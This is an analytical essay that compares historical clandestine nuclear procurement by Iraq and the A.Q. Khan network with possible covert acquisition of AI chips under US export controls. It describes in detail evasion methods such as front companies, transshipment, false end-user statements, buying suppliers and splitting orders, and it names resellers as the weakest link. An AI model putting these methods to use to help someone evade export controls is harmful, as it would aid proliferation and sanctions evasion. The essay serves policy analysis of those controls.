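# Lessons from clandestine nuclear procurement networks for covert AI hardware acquisition

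## Controlled goods, export licences and what each buyer needs

Export controls are laws that require a seller to get its government's permission before sending certain goods abroad. States that expect a refusal have often evaded these controls through a procurement network, meaning the buyers, middlemen, suppliers, shippers and banks through which a hidden customer obtains goods. Three of the best-documented cases involve the gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning cylinder that separates uranium isotopes. Iraq before 1991, the network of the Pakistani metallurgist A.Q. Khan, and Iran all obtained centrifuge technology that supplier countries had meant to keep from them. Since October 2022 the United States has placed comparable controls on AI chips, the processors used to build and run large AI models, and prosecutors have charged several groups with smuggling them to China.

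A state under embargo, or one that has signed an agreement limiting AI development, might try to acquire tens of thousands of AI chips in secret. The record of secret nuclear procurement is one guide to its chances of success. *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, drew a direct analogy with Iran and North Korea, which built their nuclear programmes by smuggling dual-use goods (goods with both civilian uses and weapons or other controlled uses). The paper estimated that one leading AI lab would need thousands or even tens of thousands of chips. The largest clusters have since grown well beyond that.

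Much depends on what stands between an order and its delivery, and on what exactly the buyer has to order.

### One order from enquiry to delivery

Take a made-up order. A data-centre company in Malaysia asks an American server maker for 500 servers, each holding eight of Nvidia's H200 chips.

The seller first looks the product up on the control list, a government catalogue of goods that need a licence for at least some destinations. Each entry on the US list has a code. AI chips above a certain performance fall under 3A090, and computers that contain them fall under 4A090. Most goods that are not on the list are classed as EAR99, and exporters can ship them almost anywhere without a licence. *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, an industry guide from the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that whether an export needs a licence generally depends on the item's classification,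 the destination, the end user and the end use. The end user is the party that will finally use the goods, which may not be the party that orders them.

The seller asks for an end-user statement, a signed declaration of who will use the goods and for what, but collecting the statement isn't enough. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, point out that a "red flag" in a transaction obliges the exporter to inquire, and that avoiding the relevant information gives the exporter no protection.

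The licence application comes next. In the US, it goes to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers and enforces dual-use export controls. BIS and other departments review it, and BIS may send someone to check that the buyer is what it claims to be. If the application is approved, the exporter or its freight forwarder files an electronic declaration before the goods leave the country and receives a number as proof of filing. The shipment travels with an invoice and either an air waybill or a bill of lading, the carrier's record of the contents, sender and recipient. The receiving warehouse logs the arrival.

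Anyone who holds all these papers can check whether the names, quantities and destinations agree with the licence. Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of that check as low, because smugglers can forge documents and hide behind obscure corporate structures. They think the check alone would work only against people of low to moderate sophistication.

The last step is a visit after delivery to check whether the goods arrived and the declared user is using them as declared. Few such visits take place. CNAS counted about 1,000 BIS end-use checks in 2021 across all controlled products, roughly a tenth of them before a licensing decision and the rest after shipment. BIS handled about 40,000 licence applications that year. Congress has since increased BIS's funding, including by 23 per cent for fiscal year 2026.

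Nearly every step relies on the declaration of who the end user is, so a hidden customer has to lie about this. If the lie succeeds, the goods can be diverted, meaning moved to a user or country that their sale did not authorise. One common tool is the front company, a firm that trades under its own name while buying for a hidden customer. Morrison Foerster cites the Florida company Janford Realtor. According to a 2025 indictment, it had no legitimate role in the chip industry but ordered AI chips using fake contracts that named end users in Malaysia and Thailand. Another tool is transshipment, which means sending goods through a third country on the way to their real destination. Prosecutors allege that ALX Solutions, a Californian firm founded 20 days after the licence requirement for its chips began, routed them through freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia. The firm failed a BIS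 end-use check in Singapore. Transshipment makes good cover because it is also an ordinary part of trade, and some ports depend on it for their business.

All of this would have looked familiar to anyone who had studied nuclear smuggling. *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks* (2003), a collection on Iraq and Pakistan from the Institute for Science and International Security, already had separate headings for middlemen, offshore companies and false end-user statements.

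### Catch-all controls

Buyers can avoid licensing by reading the control list and ordering goods just below its thresholds. If the list covers pumps above a certain capacity, a slightly smaller pump needs no licence. Iraq made many of its purchases this way during the 1980s. When inspectors traced its equipment back to suppliers after the 1991 Gulf War, many of the sales turned out to have been legal.

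Governments responded partly by lengthening their lists of controlled goods. In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of exporting states that coordinates nuclear export rules, agreed on a list of dual-use goods. Governments also introduced catch-all controls, which require a licence for unlisted goods when the exporter knows or suspects a forbidden use. The United States adopted its version in 1991, and the European Union included one in its first common dual-use regulation in 1994.

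A catch-all control usually applies if the exporter knows or suspects that the goods are meant for a prohibited use, or if the government notifies the exporter that a particular sale needs a licence. A notice binds even an exporter who suspects nothing. In August 2022 the US government sent Nvidia a letter that stopped it from selling its A100 and H100 chips to China without a licence, some weeks before the general rules came out. But the government can send a notice only if an official has heard about the order, and a convincing front company gives the exporter no reason for suspicion. Catch-all controls did at least stop exporters from defending a sale on the grounds that the part was not on the list.

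### The centrifuge shopping list

A gas centrifuge spins gaseous uranium so fast that the heavier isotope, uranium-238, drifts towards the wall. Uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction, stays nearer the middle. The speed determines most of what a buyer needs, because at that speed ordinary materials break apart, ordinary bearings wear out and air causes too much drag.

| What the programme needs | What it is for | Who else buys it |
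|---|---|---|
| High-strength steel or aluminium, or carbon fibre | The rotor, the tube that spins | Aircraft makers, toolmakers, sports-goods firms |
| Bearings and ring magnets | Holding the rotor upright with very little friction | Makers of motors and instruments |
| Vacuum pumps, valves and gauges | Removing the air around the rotor | Food, drug and electronics factories |
| Frequency converters | Supplying the motors with fast, steady alternating current | Textile mills, machine shops |
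| Precision machine tools | Making the parts at home | Car and aircraft industries |

The right-hand column shows why these goods are hard to police. Almost every item has a large civilian market, so a seller who gets an enquiry for vacuum pumps will first assume they are for a factory, not a weapons programme. The machine tools also let a state with enough raw material make its own parts instead of buying them finished, which leaves fewer orders for anyone to notice.

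An enrichment programme needs thousands of centrifuges because each one does very little. Natural uranium is about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, while weapons material is usually around 90 per cent. The two main isotopes differ in weight by little more than 1 per cent, so a single centrifuge raises the proportion of uranium-235 only slightly, and it holds very little gas at a time. Engineers therefore link centrifuges in series to raise the enrichment and in parallel to raise the quantity. Analysts measure enrichment work in "separative work units". Producing enough weapons-grade material for one bomb from natural uranium takes roughly 5,000 units, and a simple early centrifuge provides about one unit a year. A programme making one bomb a year would therefore need about 5,000 working centrifuges, plus replacements for those that break.

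### The AI cluster and the chip sales chain

The list for an AI cluster is shorter. The buyer needs chips, which come mounted in servers, typically eight in each. Fast switches and cables join the servers so that thousands of chips can work on one model. Much like any data centre, the cluster also needs storage, electrical transformers, backup power, cooling and a building. The main controlled items are the chips and the servers that contain them.

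A buyer of 20,000 H100 chips would still need 2,500 eight-chip servers. Each server draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so together they would need about 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. The chips would cost $800 million at $40,000 each, the price CNAS assumed in 2023.

A centrifuge programme could buy lathes and steel and make rotors itself. Nearly every state lacks that option for chips of this class, because only a handful of companies can manufacture them. China is a partial exception because it has its own chip industry, though CNAS expected Chinese chips to lag for years. Anyone else has to buy the finished product, which at the top end mostly means Nvidia's chips.

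Nvidia designs its chips, and TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, makes them. Avellar and Grunewald describe several routes by which the chips reach customers. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia, some from server makers such as Dell, Super Micro, Lenovo, Gigabyte or HPE, and some from resellers, who get their stock from distributors. There are only a few major distributors, mainly TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow, but resellers are numerous, often small, and spread around the world. The chips end up in a data centre, whose owner may use them or rent them out by the hour.

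Legal accountability weakens as chips move down the supply chain. Nvidia and the server makers aren't legally responsible for what happens to chips after a distributor or reseller sells them, unless they had "knowledge" that the reseller meant to divert them. Foreign resellers are still bound by US law, and BIS can fine them on its own authority. But arresting one requires an indictment and extradition, and tracing chips through a foreign company's records may be impractical without help from that company's government. A covert buyer would therefore have good reason to buy from resellers.

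### US rules on AI chip exports in December 2026

BIS has changed these rules twice this year. Its latest text refers to the same AI chips as "SI semiconductors" because an executive order has replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official usage.

Every chip on the list needs a licence to go to China or Macau, and until January the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumed denial for all of them. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, moved the H200 and weaker chips to case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must have a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second and a "total processing performance" below 21,000. Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H200 scores about 15,800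 and qualifies, but its newer B200 scores about 36,000, so BIS still presumes denial.

Under the policy, the exporter must certify that no American customer will wait longer because of the sale, and that shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it has shipped to American customers. The buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and an independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment. The policy covers only exports from the United States, so chips made in Taiwan must first pass through the United States, where they face a 25 per cent tariff.

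Little of this trade is taking place at present. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Washington approved ten Chinese buyers and that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter to 25 October. In November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that shipments had stopped, without giving a reason. Beijing has also been restricting imports, and around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong that month pending its approval.

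Whether a buyer needs a licence depends on its ownership as well as its location. A subsidiary of a Chinese company needs one even if it operates in, say, Singapore. According to a lawyers' note, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), this requirement dates from November 2023, and BIS issued guidance in May 2026 to confirm that it still applied. BIS reviews these applications with a presumption of denial, including those for the H200.

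The second change took effect on 19 November. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), advanced chips now need a licence to go to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS describes as carrying a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add countries to this list. Buyers with an American parent company are exempt if the exporter reports the sales. The imaginary Malaysian order, which would have needed no licence in October if the buyer had no Chinese parent, now needs one. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the same rule also restores an older licence requirement for country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which cover countries that raise national-security or missile concerns or are under a US arms embargo. Neither requirement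 applies to Japan or most of Europe.

Nvidia responded quickly, telling Dell, Supermicro and other partners to halt server shipments to all five countries except Brazil, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia orders 4-country server shipment halt, Financial Times reports* (2026). It is unclear whether the halt is temporary.

The November rule also covers remote access to computing power. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing capacity was not an export, so a Chinese company could lawfully rent chips abroad that it could not import. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies a "significant" amount of computing to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. The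 threshold is a total processing performance of 12 million, or about 760 H100s. Data centres already above it have 90 days to get a licence. Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt. Like a catch-all control, the requirement depends on what the exporter knows, but it applies only to listed chips.

In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its restrictions on named foreign companies to the affiliates they own, which would have made it harder for a blacklisted firm to buy through an unlisted subsidiary. That gap remains open for now because BIS suspended the rule within weeks, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps it suspended until 10 January 2027.

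## How Iraq bought for its centrifuge programme before 1991

Iraq began its centrifuge programme in 1987 with an unclassified American design, already decades old, and with workshops that could not make the parts accurately enough. By mid-1990 its engineers had made two test centrifuges of a much better European type and were building a factory to produce a thousand a year. Foreigners had supplied most of what made this progress possible. *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks* gives the fullest account of how they came to do so, drawing on Iraq's declarations to inspectors, a British inquiry, German trials and interviews. Several interviewees had reasons to play down what they did, and their stories conflict in places.

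### Who placed the orders

Iraq usually ordered through state enterprises with innocuous names, such as the Nassr, Badr and Al Fao General Establishments. Nassr's products included artillery rockets, and Al Fao did military construction. The enterprises told foreign suppliers that they were buying for civilian industry. A supplier or government that saw through this claim would most likely conclude that the goods were for conventional arms, which many were prepared to overlook. The arms explanation was also partly true, because Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, ran the conventional arms and missile industries as well as the centrifuge programme, and all three needed machine tools and strong metal tubes.

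The centrifuge programme later set up its own companies, staffed by its own people. The first and most important was the Industrial Projects Company. According to *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks*, a central procurement office also mixed items from several projects into new shopping lists, so that no list resembled the needs of a single project. Intelligence agencies look for revealing combinations of purchases, such as one customer ordering vacuum valves, ring magnets and rotor steel.

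Iraq relied on a few trusted agents abroad. Anees Mansour Wadi, an Iraqi expatriate businessman, set up front companies around Europe that could pose as end users. He and a British partner, Roy Ricks, ran one called Meed International, later the Technology Engineering Group. After Iraqi nuclear staff visited Wadi at the end of 1987, the firm bought 75 items for their enrichment work for about £1.25 million and shipped them to Nassr. In Bonn, the embassy's commercial attaché, Ali Abdul Muttalib Ali, learned which German companies would cooperate and who would describe an export in the way most likely to win a licence.

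An Iraqi centrifuge expert explained in 1993 that these agents would ask a new supplier for a few samples, then a few more, and never rush into a contract. The first orders were often legal and paid very well, so by the time a doubtful order came, the supplier might depend on Iraqi money.

### Buying the suppliers, including Matrix Churchill

In 1987 Iraq began buying the suppliers themselves through the Al Arabi Trading Company, a Baghdad firm that passed for a private business and whose director denied any link to the government. In July Al Arabi secretly bought half of H+H Metalform, a German machine maker whose financial problems had kept it from accepting a large Iraqi contract. In October it bought a British company, which became the Technology and Development Group (TDG), led by Safa al Habobi, the head of Nassr.

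TDG set up a subsidiary, TMG Engineering, which bought TI Machine Tools of Coventry on 23 October 1987. TI Machine Tools was a leading British toolmaker that had been close to bankruptcy. The new owners renamed it Matrix Churchill. TDG held 89 per cent of TMG, and four Matrix Churchill directors, including the managing director, Paul Henderson, held the remaining 11 per cent, according to the chapter *Matrix Churchill Group* in *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks*. Habobi became chairman. The company publicly described its new owners as a group of European and Middle Eastern investors.

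Matrix Churchill made computer-controlled lathes, which cut a spinning piece of metal to a programmed shape. These lathes can make car parts or fuses for shells, and the company would adapt a machine to make a particular part. It stated civilian uses on its export licence applications. British intelligence had informants in the company and knew the stated uses were false, but the government allowed most of the sales. By 1989 the company's annual turnover had reached about £40 million, more than £10 million of it from Iraq.

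Few if any of the lathes served the centrifuge programme before the war, though inspectors later rated several as highly suitable for making centrifuge parts. The Coventry workshop contributed more, making over 600 centrifuge components from Iraqi drawings during 1989 and early 1990. It made 10 to 30 each of more than 30 different parts, including bearings and magnet housings. An independent engineering firm might have asked what the parts were for, but Matrix Churchill's chairman was working for the customer.

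On the day TMG bought the Coventry firm, it also bought Matrix Churchill Corporation in Ohio, which had been selling the British machines in North America. That December the Ohio company opened a procurement department, which took requests from TDG, from Iraqi establishments and from Iraq's commercial attaché in Washington. The department found American manufacturers to fill them and charged a commission of 2 to 7 per cent. TMG expected to buy $150 million of goods this way, and by 1990 the department had handled more than 180 enquiries. One contract, worth $13.8 million, was for a factory to make tungsten carbide cutting tools, with equipment from about 25 American vendors.

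Most of these goods had a plausible civilian purpose. None of the sales had a clear link to the nuclear programme, except possibly a proposed copper-wire plant, and American prosecutors decided they could not prove a breach of export law.

One of the Ohio firm's contracts suggests that changing the purchaser's name could help Iraq get around export controls. In 1988 Nassr ordered a glass-fibre plant worth $14.75 million, and Iraq later replaced Nassr as purchaser with a body called TECHCORP. In February 1990 the US State Department warned nine governments that Nassr was seeking glass- and carbon-fibre technology for possible use in missiles and uranium enrichment. In mid-May the Commerce Department was leaning towards refusing a licence for the plant's technology, but two weeks later, under pressure from the company and the Iraqi government, it decided that no licence was needed. Its officials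 may not have realised that Nassr was the original customer, or this grade of glass fibre may have been too weak to fall under the State Department's warning.

### Credit from a bank in Atlanta

By some estimates, Iraq owed $60 billion by 1988 after its long war with Iran, and many bankers expected a lack of credit to end its industrial purchases. The Atlanta branch of Banca Nazionale del Lavoro (BNL), a bank owned by the Italian government, provided the credit that let Iraq keep buying.

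The branch had been lending Iraq money for American farm goods since 1985. According to the *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks* chapter *BNL*, it signed four more agreements, worth $2.16 billion, with the Central Bank of Iraq between February 1988 and April 1989 to pay for industrial goods. BNL's head office in Rome had authorised only $100 million in farm loans and $50 million to the Central Bank of Iraq.

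About $800 million went straight to exporters through letters of credit, in which a bank promises to pay a seller who presents the right documents, such as shipping papers. The letters of credit left a record of who had sold what. The branch lent another $800 million off the books by paying it into Iraqi accounts in the United States. The only paperwork for some of these payments was a fax from TDG in London to the branch manager, Christopher Drogoul, listing companies and the amounts Iraq owed them. The exporters did not always know where the money came from, and the bank learned little or nothing about the goods.

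US officials raided the branch in August 1989 after employees informed on it. About $600 million of the credit was still unspent. Iraq threatened to stop paying interest, and in January 1990 BNL agreed to let it use the rest.

Published totals for the lending vary widely. *Fed Penalizes Italian Bank* (Los Angeles Times, 1991) cited congressional figures of $2.9 billion approved and about $1.8 billion paid out. Henry Gonzalez, who chaired the House Banking Committee, later gave a total of more than $5 billion, including nearly $100 million that went to the Matrix Churchill companies. His total probably includes the farm loans.

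It is also unclear how much of the money from the Atlanta loans paid for centrifuges. Many of the purchases were civilian, and the known centrifuge contracts were worth millions or tens of millions of dollars. At least one important order, for rotor steel, went through a different bank. The loans paid for the wider industrial purchases that served as cover for the centrifuge orders.

### H+H Metalform as supplier, agent and recruiter

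H+H Metalform built flow-forming machines, which squeeze a thick metal blank into a thin, seamless tube. Missile makers need such tubes, and centrifuge makers need them for rotors. In early 1988 the Iraqis were having trouble with a flow-forming machine from a rival German firm, Leifeld. Dietrich Hinze, one of H+H's owners, persuaded them that his company's machine would work better. They signed a contract for 6.3 million Deutschmarks (DM) that December, and the machine reached Iraq by truck through Turkey a year later.

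H+H also agreed to make about 50 rotors out of maraging steel, an exceptionally strong alloy, but failed. According to the minutes of a July 1989 meeting, the Iraqis complained that H+H needed to put in much more effort. Hinze said afterwards that the rollers in his machines had not been precise enough for centrifuge work.

He was more successful as a purchasing agent. According to *Iraq's Acquisition of Gas Centrifuge Technology*, in *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks*, when the Iraqis wanted something, he telephoned the companies that made it until one agreed to see them. Many refused, but he always found one. The Iraqis had a cover story for each visit. They told the vacuum-equipment maker Leybold that they needed valves and pipes to repair the reactor that Israel had bombed in 1981, and they told an aluminium company that they wanted its tubes for the oil industry.

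One of the programme's German advisers knew that dentists' drills contain tiny pins and balls that would suit the bottom bearing of a centrifuge, and that the manufacturers were unlikely to be suspicious. Hinze and an Iraqi official spent about a week in Switzerland and bought roughly 1,000 sets of these parts.

H+H helped Iraq most by introducing it to three men who had worked on centrifuges at MAN New Technology in Munich. MAN was a contractor to Urenco, the British, Dutch and German enrichment company.

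Walter Busse had run the manufacture of steel centrifuges at MAN. By 1988 he had retired and was working as a consultant, reportedly to stop his son from losing his house. Hinze took him to Baghdad that spring. The Iraqis showed them about 120 drawings, and the two men explained how to make the parts, which machines to use and who sold them.

Busse recommended Bruno Stemmler, a former colleague who was still at MAN and resented his treatment there. Stemmler flew to Baghdad in August 1988 with a stack of centrifuge papers 20 to 30 centimetres thick. The papers included classified drawings of early Urenco-type machines, which were far better than the design Iraq was working on. Iraqi officials later said that this visit had given them "a clear road". Stemmler earned at least DM 150,000 from his work for them.

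The third man, Karl Heinz Schaab, was an expert in carbon fibre, which makes even faster rotors possible. He had left MAN in 1982, bitter that his superiors had kept his name off patents, and now had a small firm that needed work. Iraq first hired him in 1989 to armour cars, for about DM 500,000. That contract gave both sides an innocent reason to be in touch. He must soon have known that Iraq was interested in centrifuges, because in his own account, quoted by the Institute for Science and International Security, he recalled that they were obviously the topic of a meeting he attended that spring.

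Schaab later made rotors and test equipment, and sold the Iraqis drawings of an advanced three-metre centrifuge for DM 100,000. Together, he and Stemmler handed over more than 150 classified reports and drawings. A German court eventually convicted Schaab of treason, as *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks* recounts.

Nearly all of these companies and individuals had money trouble. H+H and the Coventry toolmaker were both struggling when Iraq bought into them, Busse was worried about his son's debts, and Schaab could not find enough good work in Germany.

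### What Iraq had and what it lacked in 1990

The steel came through a chain of middlemen. An Iraqi centrifuge official met a French dealer by chance, and the dealer introduced the Iraqis to Muzhar Malik, a Pakistani businessman in Britain. Under a contract with a Saudi company, Malik supplied 100 tonnes of maraging steel from the Austrian firm Böhler. Two shipments left Antwerp in May and June 1989 and went by sea to Dubai, then overland to Iraq. Böhler believed the customer was Pakistan. Because of gaps in Austrian law, the steel needed no export licence, but the sellers still seem to have tried to disguise it by calling it "tool steel".

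| Item | What Iraq obtained | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Maraging steel | 100 tonnes | A reliable way to turn it into rotors |
| Flow-forming machines | One from Leifeld and one from H+H for the centrifuge programme | Enough precision for rotors |
| Carbon-fibre rotors | 38, by Schaab's count | The winding machine for making more, which got no further than Jordan |
| Other centrifuge parts | More than 600 from Matrix Churchill, plus parts from other firms | A finished factory to make them in Iraq |
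| Ring magnets | About 75 from China, which the Iraqis thought poor | The main order, from Austria, which apparently never arrived |

Some of these figures are open to dispute. The Iraq Survey Group, the US-led team that searched the country for banned weapons after the 2003 invasion, put the number of carbon-fibre rotors at about 20. The group's *Nuclear* also reports that H+H had sold Iraq nine flow-forming machines by 1991. UN inspectors found eight of them at Nassr, where Iraqi officials said the machines were used to make rockets, so most of the nine probably had nothing to do with centrifuges.

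The programme was still a long way from producing material for a bomb. Its engineers had run uranium gas through one of their two test centrifuges. They needed about 1,500 machines working together to make roughly 15 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year, which they considered enough for one weapon. An early design would require 5,000 because each machine enriches less uranium. The planned factory at Al Furat, south of Baghdad, was behind schedule.

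Skilled people were scarce too. According to *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks*, Schaab thought the senior Iraqis knew what they wanted but lacked technicians who could turn a design into instructions for a machine operator. He often did that job himself.

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and a UN embargo cut off the deliveries. *Case Studies* says that without the invasion Iraq would probably have had centrifuge plants by the mid-1990s, making enough material for several weapons a year. This estimate assumes that the embargo was the main obstacle and that the factory would have worked.

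### The electromagnetic programme

Iraq had a second and larger enrichment programme that outsiders knew nothing about until after the 1991 war. It used electromagnetic separation, an old technique in which a magnetic field bends the path of charged uranium-235 atoms slightly more than that of uranium-238 atoms, so the two can be collected separately. Iraq chose it in 1981, partly because most of the science was public and partly because the main equipment was not on any nuclear export control list.

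Iraq planned to import raw materials, machine tools and simple parts and to make most major components at home. The *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks* chapter *EMIS Procurement* gives power supplies as an example. The main plant, at Tarmiya, needed almost 1,500 high-voltage units. Few companies made them, and the Iraqis feared that a large order would attract attention. They bought about 40 from seven firms in four countries and copied some of them using parts that were cheap and easy to find. For graphite, they accepted the grade below nuclear quality, which needed no export permit.

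The programme still imported a great deal. Six European companies supplied more than 5,600 tonnes of soft iron for its magnets, because an Iraqi foundry could not make the right kind of iron until June 1990. A Finnish firm delivered about 540 tonnes of copper conductors and apparently never asked what they were for, though they were so specialised that the Iraqis had worried about ordering them. A Yugoslav state company built Tarmiya under a contract worth over $100 million, believing it was a factory for heavy military equipment.

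Someone could have noticed the warning signs. Iraq ordered six big iron pieces from a large European foundry. At about the same time, another European company ordered 28 pieces from the same foundry, six of them identical to Iraq's. An American manufacturer sold Iraq six power supplies, relying on an end-user statement citing radio-frequency heating and high-voltage testing. Five of the power supplies had the voltage stability that electromagnetic separation requires.

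Domestic production let Iraq avoid some of the most revealing orders, but it doesn't fully explain why the programme stayed hidden. Most of the goods Iraq did import were not on export control lists, so few sales had to be reviewed by a licensing officer who might have compared them.

### Adapting to tighter controls

Western governments grew more suspicious in the late 1980s and refused more exports. In July 1990 a joint committee of Iraq's intelligence service and its nuclear weapons programme recommended new front companies in western Europe or east Asia. Non-Iraqis would run them, the people making sensitive purchases would not know who the customer was, and the first orders would be ordinary. Within weeks, the embargo made the plan obsolete. The centrifuge programme asked several European suppliers to sign new contracts with Mitramas, a front company in Singapore, which would send the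 goods on through Jordan. Most of the goods got no further than warehouses in Amman.

UNMOVIC, the UN inspection commission whose mandate excluded nuclear purchases, later described a similar adaptation in Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programmes. *Iraq's procurement for its weapons of mass destruction programmes* (2005) describes how Iraq put more and more intermediaries between itself and the manufacturer. A broker in a third country would supply an end-user statement from that country, a trading company would place the order, and freight handlers would transship the goods to one of Iraq's neighbours. Iraq obtained over 1,000 tonnes of chemicals for making chemical weapons in this way, though each extra intermediary and bank account added to the price. It also moved its orders to countries with weak or no controls.

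A longer UN account, UNMOVIC's *Iraq's Procurement Activities*, adds that Iraq tried to buy companies to get round technology controls. TDG tried this with carbon fibre in 1989, when it and a partner bought a former aircraft factory in Northern Ireland. The British government blocked financial aid for the project after learning who the shareholders were, and TDG sold its stake.

The controls left Iraq's chemical weapons programme short of ingredients and kept its biological programme from getting the large fermenters it wanted. Iraq expected buying to become harder still, so it tried to buy more of some items than it needed and store the surplus.

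The centrifuge officials had faced much the same choice in late 1988, when they had no working prototype. A change of design could make early purchases useless, but waiting would give foreign intelligence agencies more time to notice the programme and disrupt its buying. They decided to order the machines and materials straight away. Iraq still had some of those materials after the programme ended. In 1995, it handed inspectors 17 tonnes of maraging steel and enough carbon fibre for more than 1,000 centrifuges, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons*.

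## How the Khan network made and sold an enrichment plant for Libya

Libya, which had far less industry than Iraq, hired a group that already had the suppliers, machines and engineers that Iraq's agents had to find one at a time. The group had formed around A.Q. Khan in the 1970s to supply Pakistan's centrifuge programme, and by the late 1990s it was a private business.

### From buying for Pakistan to selling abroad

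After India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, Pakistan set up an enrichment plant at Kahuta, and Khan bought equipment for it through middlemen, many of them European. According to *A.Q. Khan and onward proliferation from Pakistan* (2009), his laboratory could import and export more freely than any other Pakistani organisation. Only the president could question what he ordered.

In the mid-1980s the laboratory began moving from its first centrifuge, the P-1, to the P-2. Both followed Urenco designs. The P-2's maraging steel rotor can spin about twice as fast as the P-1's aluminium one, so it enriches more uranium. The switch left Khan with surplus P-1s and parts. He also began ordering more than Pakistan needed, apparently without anyone in the government noticing, and he and his suppliers sold the excess.

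Iran was the network's first known customer, in 1987. In 1990 a middleman offered Iraq centrifuge technology and a bomb design. He asked for $5 million in advance and a 10 per cent commission on everything the network bought for Iraq, and proposed to deliver through a company in Dubai. The Iraqis suspected a sting and asked for a sample, and no deal seems to have followed.

The dealers around Khan were motivated mainly by greed, according to a Carnegie Endowment (2006) analysis. *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2005) attributes other motives to Khan himself, including pan-Islamism and hostility to Western controls on nuclear technology.

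How much Pakistan's leaders knew about the sales is still disputed. In Libya's case, the evidence points to a private deal. Pakistan had no strategic reason to arm Libya, and most of the work happened after the government removed Khan from his laboratory in March 2001.

### What Libya ordered

Libya first told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, that its modern centrifuge programme dated from 1995. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) gives a longer history, which Libya supplied after members of the network told inspectors about earlier contacts. Khan offered Libya centrifuge technology in January 1984, but Libya declined because it lacked the people and industry for it. In 1991 it bought some P-1 designs and parts, and thought it had overpaid. A UN embargo in 1992 left much of the equipment it had ordered in storage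 in Dubai, where Iranian scientists later saw and received some of it.

Libya went back to the network in 1995. Two years later it received 20 assembled P-1s and most of the parts for another 200. In September 2000 it received two P-2s previously used in Pakistan. It then ordered 5,000 P-2s and later raised the number to 10,000. It also ordered the vacuum equipment, piping, motors and gas-handling systems to run them. It wanted 20 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich, and a workshop to make parts. Albright and Hinderstein estimate that the finished plant could have produced enough uranium for about ten weapons a year.

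A P-2 has roughly 100 different components, so the order came to about a million parts. According to the US government, Libya paid the network at least $100 million. It is unclear how much more Libya would have owed on completion.

Libya asked the network for more than any earlier customer had. Iran and North Korea had engineers who could work from samples and drawings, but Libya had almost none. The network therefore had to make the parts, find somewhere to assemble them and help run the plant. Khan also advised the Libyans to put the centrifuges in sheds that looked like goat or camel farms.

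### Designs from Pakistan, orders from Dubai

The designs came from Pakistan. Libya eventually handed inspectors two compact disks holding full sets of P-1 and P-2 drawings, with instructions for assembly and testing.

Buhary Syed Abu Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai, found workshops to make the parts in the drawings, arranged shipping and handled money for the Libyan order. He ran the SMB Group, a family computer-trading company, and had met Khan in the 1980s while selling air-conditioning equipment to his laboratory. Much of what is known about Tahir's role comes from a report by Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004), which relies heavily on his own account. The police also had a reason to treat the Malaysian company involved leniently, because according to Dawn's *Malaysia to investigate N-related supply* (2004), the prime minister's son controlled it.

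Another Dubai firm, Gulf Technical Industries, managed by the British engineer Peter Griffin and his son Paul, appears on several of the network's contracts. Tahir told the police that Peter Griffin had drawn up the plans for Libya's workshop. Both Griffins deny any wrongdoing, and *A.Q. Khan and onward proliferation from Pakistan* notes that no one had filed charges against them.

The network also used Dubai as its warehouse. Workshops sent their parts there under false end-user statements, and the network repackaged them for Libya. Some goods passed through Dubai's free zone more than once. The IAEA traced the equipment to companies and individuals in 13 countries.

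### The factory at Shah Alam

Tahir first planned to make the aluminium parts in Turkey, but in 2001 he took the job to the Scomi Group, a Malaysian oil and gas services company, describing it as work for the petroleum industry. A Scomi subsidiary, Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE), opened a factory at Shah Alam, near Kuala Lumpur, with a permanent staff of about 30.

Tahir supplied the factory's technical consultant, Urs Tinner, a Swiss engineer whose father had dealt with Khan since the 1980s. Tinner started full-time in April 2002. He imported computer-controlled lathes and machining centres from Britain and France, some of them through his father and his brother's company. He recommended buying raw material from Bikar Metal Asia, the Singapore subsidiary of a German metal dealer, which sold SCOPE 300 tonnes of aluminium bars and tubes.

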